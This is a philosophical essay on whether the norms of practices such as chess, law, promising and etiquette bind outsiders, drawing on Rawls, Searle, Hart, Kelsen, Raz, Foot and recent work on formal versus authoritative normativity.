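# Whether the Norms of a Practice Bind People Outside It

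## The question and the form of the argument

In chess, a player whose king is attacked is in check and must respond on the next move by moving the king to safety, blocking the attack or capturing the attacker. Someone walking past the table has no such duty, even if they know the rules and see the saving move before the player does.

A practice is an activity whose rules define its moves, roles and mistakes. Examples include chess, promising, criminal trials and parliaments. The norms of a practice are the standards by which an act within it counts as required, allowed or wrong. A participant is anyone engaged in the practice, and an outsider is anyone who never joined it or has left it. A chess player who would rather be elsewhere is still a participant, and the rules still require that player to answer a check, though one can fairly ask whether they give the player any reason to comply.

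Philosophers have hoped to derive ethics from norms like these. The rules of chess are easier to establish than the requirements of morality, so moral conclusions derived from the rules of a practice would seem better supported. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, for example, the American philosopher John Searle (1964) argued from the fact that a man had uttered the words of a promise to the conclusion that he ought to pay five dollars. But moral claims usually apply to everyone, and the norms of chess do not apply to a passer-by. The question is whether the conclusions philosophers draw from a practice hold for people who stay outside it.

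### Rules that summarise and rules that define

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) used "practice" as a technical term for any activity structured by a system of rules that defines offices, moves, penalties and defences. He wanted to defend utilitarianism, which judges acts or institutions by how much good they produce. Critics had objected that a utilitarian would punish an innocent man, or break a promise, whenever doing so was best on the whole. Rawls replied that justifying a practice differs from justifying an act within it. He imagined a son asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father can't answer by citing the robbery and has to explain what the institution is good for.

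Rawls suspected that philosophers missed this distinction because they misunderstood what rules are. On what he called the summary view, a rule summarizes past decisions. Suppose someone has several times judged it best not to tell a dying patient the truth about the illness, and so adopts the rule of not telling. The illness, the patient's question and the evasive reply could all have occurred without the rule, which only saves people from thinking each case through again. Anyone may reconsider whether to follow the rule if a new case looks different.

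Other rules define a practice, and these come before the acts they govern rather than after them. Rawls's example is baseball. A person alone in a field can throw a ball, run, or swing a specially shaped piece of wood, but cannot steal a base, strike out or draw a walk, because those acts exist only within a game that has rules for them. Sliding into a bag outside a game is not stealing a base, even if it looks like part of it.

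This changes what a participant can sensibly ask. A batter who asks "Can I have four strikes?" is presumably asking what the rule is. If he says he knows the rule but thinks four would be best on this occasion, people will take it as a joke. He can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then he speaks as a reformer of the game, not as a batter. A participant can defend a move only by pointing to the rules. If the questioner is still unsatisfied, he is now asking why anyone should accept the practice, and citing its rules does not answer that.

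Rawls denied that his view implies that people should go along with their society's practices, and wrote that one can be "as radical as one likes" about them. In a closing footnote he added that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life, and that his conception suits legal arguments better than moral ones. His paper did the most to make the rules of practices a philosophical topic, but it does not encourage deriving a universal ethics from them.

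The distinction also bears on whom a rule binds. Kaplan (2022), in *A new problem for rules*, contrasts a society's moral rule against premarital sex with the fashion rule that a belt should match the shoes. The moral rule is meant to represent reasons that people think exist anyway. If those reasons are real, which is far from certain, they may well apply to someone who has never heard of the rule. The fashion rule is not meant to represent any earlier duty to match, though people may have had good grounds for creating it. It is therefore harder to explain how a rule that defines a practice could bind outsiders, since there need not be an earlier reason that already applied to them.

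### Constitutive and regulative rules

Searle turned Rawls's two ways of thinking about rules into two kinds of rule. He restates the contrast in "Constitutive Rules", a short paper in a 2018 special issue of the journal Argumenta. A regulative rule governs something people could do without it. Americans could drive before any rule told them to keep to the right. A constitutive rule helps to make up the activity it governs. The rule that the king moves one square at a time helps to constitute chess, together with the other rules, even though it looks like an ordinary instruction. People who ignore enough of those rules are not playing chess. Searle credits Rawls as the forerunner, but the issue's editors, Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec, found an earlier one in Czesław Znamierowski, a Polish legal scholar who lectured in Lwów in 1923 on "construction norms", without which certain acts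 could not exist.

Regulative rules typically take the form of a command, "Do X". For constitutive rules, Searle proposed the formula "X counts as Y in context C". In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he gives the example of chess, where moving a knight to a certain square counts as putting the opposing king in check, and a certain type of check counts as checkmate. The formula can also be applied repeatedly. Uttering certain words counts as making a promise, making a certain sort of promise counts as entering a legal contract, and entering a certain sort of contract counts as getting married.

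The last term of the formula, C, limits the rule to a setting, and it matters most for the outsider. A knight and a king on a board in a shop window may be placed so that the king would be in check in a game, but no one there is in check or has to move, because no one is playing.

Searle holds that constitutive rules create rights, duties and permissions, and that these give people reasons for acting that do not depend on what they want. For example, he promised to write his own paper, so he had a reason to write it whatever his other inclinations. This does not yet show that such reasons are independent of participation in the practice, since Searle did make the promise.

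A thought experiment by Hubert Schwyzer, which Lorini and Żełaniec retell, shows how much the rules of a practice leave open even for those inside it. In Schwyzer's Ruritania, a priest enacts chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish; if black mates white, there will be trouble. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, yet no one wins or loses. The rules determine what counts as mate in both places, but not why anyone should make the moves or who has a stake in the outcome.

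### Is every rule constitutive?

Some philosophers deny that constitutive rules form a special class. In *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, Morin points out that "drive on the right" also makes new acts possible, since without it nobody could commit the offence of driving on the left. The rule even fits Searle's formula, because failing to drive on the right counts as an infraction on a United States road. Conversely, the rules for the knight can easily be put in the form "Do X". For Morin, every rule is constitutive in the trivial sense that some descriptions of what people do mention it. This is nothing more mysterious than "Doris is eating an apple" mentioning an apple. He also argues that only history can show which rules are central to a practice. Queens and bishops were additions to chess, although many people feel that it would not be chess without them.

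Joseph Raz argued in the 1970s that all rules are both constitutive and regulative. Placani (2017), in *Constitutive and Regulative Rules*, grants much of this but tries to save the distinction by appealing to how rules guide people. The rule for castling, a combined move of king and rook, specifies how to castle but does not require anyone to do it. A speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour makes a demand, and Placani holds that the existence of that demand is itself a reason for those subject to it. Roversi (2021), in *In defence of constitutive rules*, gives up the idea that the two kinds differ in structure and distinguishes them by how people use a rule in a given context.

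Morin's criticism of the formula as a test for sorting rules looks sound, and "constitutive" is safer as a name for a role that a rule can play than for a kind of rule. The problem of the outsider remains either way, because the passer-by need not answer the check, whether the rule that demands it is constitutive, regulative or both. Placani's proposal does not remove the problem either, because it concerns reasons for a rule's subjects and leaves open who those subjects are. Morin's historical point also means that anyone who claims a norm belongs to a practice by its very nature, so that nobody could take part without being subject to it, needs evidence for that claim. A feeling that the practice would be unthinkable without the norm is weak evidence.

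### The argument and its missing condition

The argument that leads from a practice to a universal conclusion has four steps:

1. A certain practice has certain norms.
2. Whoever takes part in the practice is subject to those norms.
3. The norms entail a conclusion about what to do.
4. Therefore everyone ought to act on that conclusion.

In the chess case, the first three steps are true. Chess has norms, players are subject to them, and the norms entail that a player in check must respond to the check. The fourth step would imply that the passer-by must respond to it too.

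The trouble is that the fourth step drops the condition "whoever takes part". Let T(x) mean that x takes part in the practice, and let O(x) mean that x ought to do what the conclusion says. The first three steps establish only this:

For every x, if T(x), then O(x).

The fourth step asserts something stronger:

For every x, O(x).

The two statements differ only about outsiders, the people for whom T(x) is false. An argument from the first statement to the second must show either that there are no outsiders, because nobody can stand outside the practice, or that outsiders ought to do the same thing anyway, which requires a further principle from beyond the practice. Otherwise, an outsider can accept every premise and reject the conclusion.

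*Hart, Rawls, Searle*, a paper on the kinds of "ought" found in social institutions, makes the same point with baseball. After four bad pitches the batter ought to go to first base, but no one is obliged to play baseball, and a player can walk off the field at any time. A professional who did so would probably lose the job, but that is a separate matter.

The missing condition is obvious in chess but much easier to overlook when the practice is promising or arguing, partly because nearly every reader already takes part, and partly because the conclusion may sound right on its own. The claim that everyone ought to keep their promises already has a good deal of support, so an argument for it from the rules of promising can seem more convincing than it is.

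The word "ought" may also change meaning. In the third step it means "ought, according to these rules", but in the fourth it seems to mean "ought" without qualification. This second shift affects participants too, because the fact that the rules of chess require a move does not by itself show that the bored player has good reason to make it.

### Three questions about the outsider

People who ask whether a norm "binds" an outsider may mean any of three things: whether it applies to the outsider, in the sense of covering the outsider's conduct; whether it gives the outsider a reason to act; or whether it could hold for everyone, whatever practices they have joined.

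A norm can apply to someone without giving that person a reason to follow it. A man who thinks fashion is silly, for example, might wear a brown belt with black shoes. His outfit is a mistake under the rule that belts should match shoes, but Kaplan notes that the rule's existence doesn't settle whether he has any genuine reason to change.

A person can also have a reason to act a certain way when the norm does not apply to them. The rules about moving chess pieces apply to the players, not to passers-by. A passer-by still has a good reason not to sweep the pieces off the board, but it comes from what the players would lose, and it would be much the same if they were building a house of cards.

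A norm can apply to some people who never agreed to it without applying to everyone. A speed limit covers foreign visitors who had no say in it, and it may well give them a reason to slow down, but it does not apply to people who never drive. In an example from *Hart, Rawls, Searle*, basketball players may foul an opponent several times to prevent a score, but they may not stab him. The rules of basketball are hardly the source of that prohibition, which also covers spectators and people outside the arena. A league can change the number of fouls it allows, but it could not make stabbing acceptable by amending its rulebook. Anyone who derives a universal norm from the rules of a practice therefore has to explain why the norm would still hold if the participants changed those rules.

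## Internal and external standpoints in law

Few people choose the legal system they live under, whereas chess players choose to play. In law, people can therefore easily be subject to a practice's rules without accepting them. The tax office, for example, holds that people owe income tax even if they think the government has no right to rule them.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built much of *The Concept of Law* (1961) around the difference between internal and external standpoints. He wanted to replace the theory of the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who held that laws are orders backed by threats, issued by a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. Hart thought that no combination of orders, threats and habits could amount to a rule.

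### Habits and rules

In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart compares the habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with the rule that men bare their heads in church. In both cases most of the group does the same thing. Nobody has to object if one cinema-goer stays at home, but a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism. The others think keeping it on is a good reason to criticize him, and usually he agrees. A habit can also exist without anyone noticing it, since each person might go to the cinema without knowing that the rest do, but a rule exists only if at least some members regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group.

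Hart illustrates the internal aspect of rules with chess. Players all move the queen in the same way, which an observer could record as a habit. But each player also has views about how everyone should move it. They criticize wrong moves, demand that opponents correct them, and admit their own mistakes. Hart calls this a "critical reflective attitude", and a person who takes it towards a rule has the internal point of view, or internal standpoint. The attitude isn't a feeling, because people can accept a rule without feeling compelled.

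A group can have a rule even if a minority breaks it and refuses to treat it as a standard for anyone, so a dissenter can't abolish a rule by rejecting it. Hart declines to say how large the minority may be, and compares the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

### Being obliged and having an obligation

Hart's best-known example is a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart points out that if the victim pays, we would say he was obliged to, but not that he had an obligation to. "He was obliged to pay" is mainly about the victim's beliefs and motives. He expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. The statement also normally implies that he did pay. By contrast, a man can have an obligation to report for military service whether or not he reports, and even if he is sure nobody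 will catch him.

Some theorists, including Austin, tried to define obligation by the likelihood of punishment. Hart argues that if they were right, it would be a contradiction to say that a man had an obligation to report for service but had bribed the police and had nothing to fear, yet people say such things and understand them. His deeper objection is that this predictive theory leaves out the justification for punishment. Those who accept a rule treat a breach as their reason for punishing, not just as a sign that punishment is likely.

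On Hart's account, not every rule imposes obligations. Rules of grammar and etiquette tell people what they ought to do, but it would be misleading to speak of a duty not to say "you was". People speak of obligations when the social pressure behind a rule is serious, usually because they believe the rule protects something important and know that it may conflict with what a person wants. A person can have an obligation without feeling this pressure, as a hardened swindler does when he leaves without paying the rent.

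An obligation in this sense depends on what the group's rules require and how seriously the group takes them. One can know both things and still ask whether the swindler had a good reason to pay. He very probably did, but his neighbours' pressure alone does not show that.

### Observers, accepters and the "bad man"

Suppose someone watches a busy traffic light for several weeks and records only what happens. They will learn that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, and that drivers who don't stop tend to face hostility. For this observer, a red light is a sign of what people will do, as clouds are a sign of rain. Hart calls this the extreme external point of view. It may be enough for living among the drivers without getting into trouble, but a description limited to it can't mention rules or obligations. The drivers themselves regard the red light as a signal to stop, and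 so as a reason for stopping.

A less austere observer can report that the drivers accept a rule about red lights without personally accepting it. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart calls "In England they recognize as law", followed by whatever Parliament enacts, an external statement. A person who accepts the English system would more naturally say "It is the law that", which is an internal statement. Like a cricketer who calls "Out", the speaker applies a shared rule without mentioning that people share it.

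Some people also live under the rules but reject them, and pay attention only to the penalties. They need expressions such as "I was obliged to do it" but have no use for "I had an obligation". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called such a person the "bad man". *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro 2006) uses him to correct the common misreading of "internal" as "seen by an insider". The bad man is an insider, since he has to decide what to do about the law just as his neighbours do, but his standpoint is external because he has not accepted the rules. A participant can therefore take the external standpoint, and the chess player who would rather be elsewhere may be doing so. Shapiro suggests that "internalized" would be a better word than "internal".

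People can accept a legal system without morally approving of it. Hart allows that they may accept it out of long-term self-interest, respect for tradition, or the wish to do as others do. Shapiro notes that judges might apply the law simply to collect their pay. Such people count as accepting the system because they are disposed to follow its rules, to criticize those who break them, and to treat such criticism as legitimate.

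### A legal system that only its officials accept

A modern legal system contains too many rules for people to accept them one by one. Hart's solution is a "rule of recognition", which officials use to identify all the others. In his example, a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council is valid because the council made it under an order of the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister to make it, and the statute is valid under the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes this rule of recognition valid. It exists only because courts, officials and others use it to identify the law.

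Hart thinks most citizens have no general idea of these criteria. They know of "the law" and may obey it from fear or inertia, without thinking that they or anyone else ought to. Judges can't treat the rule of recognition this way. If each judge applied Acts of Parliament "for his part only", and saw nothing wrong with colleagues who ignored them, there would soon be no single system for the judges to apply. Hart concludes that a legal system exists if two conditions hold: people generally obey its valid rules, and officials accept its rules for identifying, changing and applying law as common standards. In an extreme case, only the officials would accept anything. He says such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike", and the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but it could still have a legal system. A society without officials could not work like this, because its rules exist only if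 most members accept them.

A subject's legal obligations therefore don't depend on whether the subject accepts the law. If the officials of a country treat its statutes as law, and a statute taxes every resident, then a resident who rejects the whole system still has a legal obligation to pay. The obligation depends on the statute's jurisdiction, meaning the range of people and situations to which it applies by its own terms. But it is hard to see how the officials' attitude could by itself give the resident a reason to pay. In the sheeplike society, for example, every official might agree that the subjects ought to report to be killed.

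Several philosophers have complained that Hart's account of law's normativity is incomplete. Bix (2023), in *What Does Law Claim?*, reports Connie Rosati's objection that Hart explains what it is for officials to treat law as normative but not what it is for law to be normative. John Finnis similarly argued that a theorist should ask whether people who think the law gives them reasons are right. The complaint identifies a real limit on what anyone can derive from Hart's theory, but it is less fair as a criticism of Hart, who was trying to describe legal systems rather than justify obedience to them.

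Bix follows Rosati in comparing law with chess, though he adds that people may be unable to escape an effective legal system's threats. He treats this as a prudential consideration. A resident who pays only because of those threats has the same kind of reason to pay as the gunman's victim.

### Kelsen's basic norm

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen also traced each law back to a higher one, but he meant something stronger by "valid" than Hart, for whom a valid rule is one that passes the system's tests. Kelsen held that a norm is valid only if people really ought to do what it prescribes, and that no fact alone can establish this. A parliament's vote for a tax, for example, does not entail that anyone ought to pay it. A higher norm has to authorize the parliament, and the chain of authorization leads back to the first constitution, which no enacted norm authorizes.

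Kelsen argued that anyone who treats the constitution as binding presupposes a basic norm, roughly that people ought to behave as the constitution prescribes. Nobody enacted this norm, and a jurist cannot prove it. But a person must presuppose it to see a vote in parliament as making law, rather than merely as some people trying to control others. Someone can decline to presuppose it without denying any fact about the parliament or the courts.

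Hart thought it misleading to say that the validity of a system's ultimate rule is "assumed". He compared this to calling the accuracy of the metre bar kept in Paris an assumption that nobody can ever prove. The bar is the standard for measurement, just as the rule of recognition is the standard officials use to judge validity. The comparison works for Hart's sense of validity but does not meet Kelsen's concern, because the fact that officials use a certain test does not explain why anyone ought to follow the rules that pass it.

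Kelsen also held that a jurist can describe the law without approving of it. He wrote that even an anarchist could, as a jurist, describe the law as a system of valid norms (quoted in Dei Vecchi 2017, *Enunciados no comprometidos y punto de vista jurídico*). Jurists who despised a legal order politically had written textbooks about it. But if "valid" means that people ought to obey, the anarchist seems to be saying something that anarchists deny.

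Kelsen replied that legal scholars use "ought" descriptively, and when Hart visited him at Berkeley, Hart pressed him on what that meant. Carpentier (2023) describes the exchange in *Legal Statements*. Hart first suggested that the scholar only mentions the lawmaker's words, as one might report that a statute contains the sentence "residents ought to pay". Kelsen disagreed because he thought scholars state what the words mean. Hart then compared the scholar to an interpreter in a prison camp. When a German officer orders the prisoners to stand up, the interpreter says "Stand up!" in English, using the words without giving the order. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin objected that a translation doesn't describe the original unless the interpreter's words are short for "the officer said 'stand up'", the reading Kelsen had already rejected.

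### Raz's detached statements

Joseph Raz tried to solve the anarchist's problem with examples from ordinary life. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes one of them in full. In it, an Orthodox Jew who knows little of his religion's law asks a Catholic friend, an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the Catholic is not giving his own view of what the man ought to do. In the other, Raz tells a vegetarian friend at a dinner party, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz is not a vegetarian and does not believe that the meat gives his friend any reason to refuse.

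Raz calls such statements detached. The speaker says what ought to be done from the standpoint of someone who accepts certain norms, without endorsing them. If a fellow vegetarian said the same words at the dinner, they would normally be a committed statement, which endorses the norm. Raz denies that detached statements report what people believe. He seems right about the Catholic expert. If most of the Orthodox Jews in a town were mistaken about some rule, his answer could be correct even though it contradicted what they believed.

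Raz needs this category because, as Dei Vecchi explains, he holds that words such as "ought" and "duty" mean the same in law as in morality, and that anyone who uses them sincerely expresses a belief in reasons that are ultimately moral. On this view, all of Hart's internal statements would express moral commitments, while his external statements would only be about people's behaviour and attitudes. Neither kind fits what a lawyer says when telling clients their legal duties without caring whether the law is just.

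Hart rejected the claim, defended by Raz, that acceptance of the law has to be moral. As Bix sets out Raz's argument, a person can justify their own conduct by self-interest, but to tell others that they must do something, one generally has to appeal to a moral obligation of theirs. Judges constantly tell others what they must do, so Raz concludes that they can accept the law in good faith only for moral reasons. Hart answered, in Carpentier's account, that judges work within a settled practice of adjudication and can sincerely apply its standards without morally approving of them. A judge may say "this is valid but iniquitous law" without contradiction. Hart's view is more plausible than Raz's as a description of judges. But "this is how we decide cases here" is a poor answer to a defendant who asks why he should accept the sentence, and Raz's argument is strong on that point.

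A detached "you ought" can be true and informative without giving the hearer a reason to act. Hart mentions that speaking as if Roman law were still in force is a vivid way to teach it. A lecturer might tell a student playing a Roman debtor, "You ought to repay the loan today." The sentence is correct if Roman law required repayment on those facts, and the student may not have known that it did. The student still has no reason to pay anyone, because there is no loan.

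Raz's remark at the dinner party is likewise correct because vegetarianism forbids eating meat and the dish contains some. Neither fact settles whether the friend has a reason to be a vegetarian. He may well have one, such as a concern for animals, but it would not come from Raz's remark. Carpentier describes detached statements as meant to guide people by giving them reasons. That fits how clients use a lawyer's advice, but giving reasons can't be part of what makes the statements true, because Raz expressly says he is not stating that his friend has a reason.

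The same words can make a detached statement or a committed one, so the shift from "ought, according to these rules" to plain "ought" is easy to miss. Philosophers have tried to justify that shift in law by appealing to consent, fair play or, in Raz's case, an account of legitimate authority, but a statement of what the law requires includes none of these justifications.

### Four readings of one sentence

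Philosophers disagree about what a detached statement means. Raz's legal example, "A ought to pay £80 income tax", is a good test case. Suppose a lawyer says this to A, a client who thinks the state has no authority over anyone, and the lawyer privately agrees with A. A good analysis should count the sentence as true if tax law requires A to pay £80, and should explain what A learns from it, without committing the lawyer to thinking that A has a reason to pay.

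McBride argues that the sentence has a hidden "if". Let I mean that A intends to conform with the law, and P that A pays the £80. The condition can go in two places:

Narrow scope: if I, then A ought to do P.

Wide scope: A ought to make it the case that if I, then P.

McBride rejects the narrow version because it would let people create duties for themselves just by intending things. Anyone who intended to be a serial killer, for example, would have a duty to murder. The wide version doesn't imply that duty, because a person can also satisfy the requirement by giving up the intention, which the norm against murder requires them to do. The "ought" comes from rationality, which requires people to take the necessary means to their ends. McBride admits that whether people have a reason to be rational is an open question, and quotes the philosopher John Broome, who found it plausible that they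 do but could not find an argument for it.

This analysis commits neither the lawyer nor the client to the law. But A does not intend to conform, and so satisfies the wide requirement without paying anything. A still owes the £80 in law, and that is surely what the lawyer was saying. McBride allows that the sentence's truth depends partly on what the law requires. It then seems simpler to say that the sentence is about what the law requires, and to leave out A's intentions.

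Luís Duarte d'Almeida took roughly this simpler route in *Legal Statements and Normative Language* (2011). Dei Vecchi reports that Duarte d'Almeida calls Raz's problem a false one, because an observer can say everything necessary with ordinary external statements. The lawyer's sentence would then mean "According to the law here, A ought to pay £80." In a line that McBride quotes, Duarte d'Almeida concludes that detached statements are "either pointless or uninformative". The vegetarian already knows that vegetarians don't eat meat, and learns only what is in the dish. McBride replies that, on his own wide-scope reading, the vegetarian also learns from this what consistency requires. That is true, but the vegetarian could work it out from the ingredients.

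Duarte d'Almeida's approach passes the test, but it leaves open what sort of fact "according to the law" describes. If it describes only what officials do and believe, it is hard to explain how a lawyer can say that the officials have all misread a statute. Another critic, Nicola Muffato, argues that Duarte d'Almeida, Bulygin and Kevin Toh all presuppose, without showing it, that Raz is wrong about reasons and the meaning of "ought". Dei Vecchi finds this convincing. He adds that even if the critics are right, nobody can say what the law requires without using some norms, such as the criteria for which rules belong to the system, and he takes using them to mean adopting the internal standpoint. But someone can use a criterion without accepting it. A historian can use the old rules of chess to spot an illegal move in a medieval game without thinking that anyone should play by them now.

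In *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, Mullins (2018) keeps Raz's distinction but explains it by what speakers suggest rather than by what their sentences mean. He relies on Paul Grice's idea of a conversational implicature, something a speaker suggests without saying it. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that not all have, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have" without contradiction. Mullins argues that "ought" statements about law likewise suggest that the rules reflect the speaker's own commitments, and that a statement is detached when the speaker cancels this suggestion or the context defeats it.

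The lawyer could cancel the implicature of endorsement by saying, "You ought to pay £80, though I would abolish the tax tomorrow", and in a law office would hardly need the second half. The implicature analysis also explains why the same sentence sounds like an endorsement when a politician says it in a speech. It fits the lawyer's sentence best of the four analyses, and it is compatible with Duarte d'Almeida's view of what the sentence literally says. But the implicature concerns only the speaker. If the lawyer did not cancel it, A would learn that the lawyer supports the tax, which does not by itself give A a reason to pay it.

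Toh reads Hart as an expressivist, someone who thinks that certain statements mainly express an attitude rather than describe a fact. On this reading, a judge who says "A ought to pay £80" expresses acceptance of the norms that require the payment. This fits Hart's remark that people who make internal statements "manifest their own acceptance" of the rules. According to Dei Vecchi, Toh treats detached statements as a special kind of internal statement. The lawyer is then a difficult case, because her sentence would normally express acceptance of norms that she does not accept. Something else has to take the place of acceptance, perhaps adopting the norms temporarily to give advice.

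Hart's text does not settle the matter in Toh's favour. Hart also writes that to call a rule valid means that it satisfies all the criteria of the rule of recognition, and that this is wrong only in that it might hide the internal character of such statements. On this account, a statement of validity seems to be a factual claim that also conveys an attitude. Expressivism in general also faces an objection from the philosopher Peter Geach. Someone who says "If A ought to pay £80, A should sell the bicycle" does not express acceptance of the tax. Yet "A ought to pay £80" must mean the same there as in the lawyer's advice, or A could not combine the two and conclude that A should sell the bicycle. Expressivists have offered several replies, but none has won general agreement.

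## Applying to someone and giving them a reason

A tax law can apply to a resident who rejects it without giving that resident a reason to pay. In two papers from the early 1970s, the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that the same is true of etiquette and might be true of morality. She was arguing against Immanuel Kant, who held that moral requirements are categorical imperatives, which, unlike hypothetical imperatives, do not depend on a person's desires or interests.

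### Foot's argument from etiquette

Most advice is hypothetical. Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971) gives the example of telling a man what he should do, assuming he wants a particular job. If he no longer wants it, the adviser has to take the "should" back. A moral "should" doesn't have to be taken back in this way. A man who could get away with stealing still should not steal, even if he turns out not to care about his neighbours.

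Foot pointed out that club rules and etiquette share this feature with morality. Suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The remark still stands even if the member is resigning tomorrow and would be delighted to be known as an iconoclast. Likewise, the rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who sensibly decides to ignore it.

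Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The moral "should" applies to people whatever they want.
2. The "should" of etiquette and club rules also applies to people whatever they want.
3. The "should" of etiquette and club rules does not by itself give anyone a reason to act.
4. So a "should" can apply to people whatever they want without giving them a reason to act.
5. So the fact that the moral "should" applies to everyone does not by itself show that everyone has a reason to be moral.

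The argument depends mostly on the third step. Foot returned to it in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She wrote that considerations of etiquette have no "automatic reason-giving force" (quoted in Hauptli's 2013 notes on the paper), and that a man might be right to say he had no reason to do what etiquette requires.

She also posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks that every unconditional "should" gives a reason. Either people can create reasons by making up silly rules and stating them with an unconditional "should", or such a "should" does not always give a reason. Hardly anyone will accept the first option. On the second, a defender of morality has to explain why the moral "should" gives a reason when some others do not. Some philosophers reply that moral considerations "just do" give reasons, but a devotee of etiquette could say the same about etiquette.

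Foot thought Kant's best argument was that nobody can opt out of morality. She agreed that this is true in one sense. A man can avoid being a bad husband by not marrying, or a bad carpenter by not taking up carpentry, but no way of life exempts him from being correctly called unjust, or from being correctly called rude. Kant needed to show that immoral action is irrational, since everyone has reason to do what is rational, and Foot thought his attempts had failed.

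So far, the only conclusion is that one popular argument for the authority of morality does not work. Foot went further and concluded that a person who cares nothing for moral ends may truthfully deny having any reason to pursue them. In the 1972 paper she suggested that the sense of having to be moral might be only a feeling, just as people can feel that they are falling without believing that they are moving downward. She did not think this made morality fragile. Moral people could see themselves as volunteers rather than conscripts, and the citizens of Leningrad had held out through the siege without worrying that their loyalty was only contingent.

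The comparison with etiquette shows that an unconditional "should" can apply to someone without giving them a reason, but it does not show that the moral "should" works this way. To reach that bolder conclusion, Foot also had to assume that people's reasons depend on their desires or interests.

### An early reply and a change of mind

Gilbert (1971), in *Foot-Notes*, objected that etiquette depends on people's attitudes in a way that morality does not. If nobody cared about third-person invitations, it would be senseless to go on answering them in the third person. He imagined a guest who sits down before his hostess does, which may not matter at all if she thinks such rules are silly. But a guest who breaks a child's arm because the child reached for the bread without asking is a brute, even if the hostess thinks the rules of morality are silly too.

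Gilbert is right about the difference, and it matters for any attempt to model morality on a practice, since most practices depend on somebody caring about them. But his example does not refute Foot. She agreed that moral criticism applies to people who reject morality, but asked whether they have a reason to act differently. Gilbert concedes that a wholly indifferent man has no reason to behave morally, adding only that such a man has no reason to behave immorally either.

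He could have said something stronger. The child's injury looks like a reason not to break the arm, whatever the guest wants. If so, Foot's bolder conclusion is false, though the reason comes from what happens to the child and not from the word "should".

Foot came to reject the bolder conclusion. In *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?*, quoted in the forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explained that she had held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action", on which a person's reasons always depend on what that person wants. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she started instead from an idea of her friend Warren Quinn's. According to Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural*, Quinn thought that people cannot deliberate rationally without some conception of goodness. Foot's own conception, according to *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature*, appealed to objective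 goods and to patterns in the life of a species. On this view, a person who knows that children are born helpless but sees no reason why anyone should help them is reasoning badly, even if he has made no error in logic.

The five steps still hold after this change of mind, because Foot gave up only her assumption about desires. Her new account doesn't derive reasons from the rules of a practice either. Nobody joins or leaves the human species, so the account would apply to everyone if it worked, but it needs a defence of natural goodness that no set of rules can provide.

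### Formal and authoritative normativity

Philosophers now describe Foot's gap by distinguishing two kinds of normativity. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, call a norm generically normative if something can meet or fail to meet it. Recipes and the rules of board games count, as do standards that nobody has ever used, such as one that requires winking every thirty seconds for the next week. Other writers call this "formal" normativity. Authoritative normativity, also called "robust", concerns what a person really should do, think or feel. An authoritative reason therefore really counts in favour of acting, and not only according to some set of rules.

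In their example of a formal norm, seven-year-old Lyra has a treehouse club with a rule that everyone in the treehouse must wear a hat at all times. An adult who isn't a member leans in through the door without a hat to announce dinner. The adult has broken the rule, because Lyra stated it as covering everyone in the treehouse, not just members. But the rule gives the adult no reason to put on a hat. If Lyra extended the rule to the whole street, it still wouldn't give anyone a reason to wear one.

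McPherson and Plunkett illustrate authority with the case of a person who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, while prudence, or her own interest, favours taking the money and running. She knows what each standard requires, yet she still asks what she ought to do. This "ought" seems to concern more than what one standard among many requires.

Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, offers a rough test for sorting standards. People can ignore a merely formal standard, or break it on purpose, without having made any sort of mistake in doing so. Ignoring an authoritative standard is a mistake. Applied to five familiar standards, the distinction gives these results:

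| Standard | What follows if it is formally normative | Is it also authoritative? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A player in check must respond, and a passer-by need not. | No. The rule alone gives neither of them a reason. |
| Etiquette | A guest who ignores it is rude, even if he thinks it is silly. | No, though he may have other reasons to be polite. |
| Law | A resident who rejects the state still owes the tax. | Baker says no, but allows that a person facing a life sentence might disagree. |
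| Prudence | A person who wrecks her own health acts imprudently, whether or not she cares. | Baker says it arguably is. |
| Morality | A cruel act is wrong, whoever does it. | Baker says it arguably is. Foot denied it in 1972. |

All five standards are formally normative, so the middle column is fairly uncontroversial. Philosophers argue mostly about the last column, which nobody can fill in by reading the rules more closely.

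Formal norms lack authority for participants as well as for outsiders. McPherson and Plunkett imagine a chess player, Sarasdat, whose tournament hall has just caught fire. Someone watching online remarks that she ought to sacrifice her bishop, because she could then force checkmate. This is true as a remark about chess, but she really ought to leave the building. Sarasdat joined the game willingly and may care about it a great deal, but the norms of chess still do not settle what she should do.

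McPherson and Plunkett admit that phrases such as "really and truly ought" point towards authority without defining it. When some philosophers say that authoritative norms "trump" the others or have a special "oomph", they are using metaphors for the thing that needs explaining. Describing the authoritative "ought" as the one that takes everything into account doesn't help either, because one can also ask what Lyra's rules require given all the facts.

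### Etiquette as a kind of fiction

Wodak (2018), in *Mere formalities*, thinks "Etiquette isn't really normative" makes sense in the same way as "Sherlock Holmes isn't really a detective", even though etiquette has many requirements. Holmes is a detective in the stories, but there is no such detective to hire. Similarly, a person laying a table might say, "I must put the fork here, but I don't really have to."

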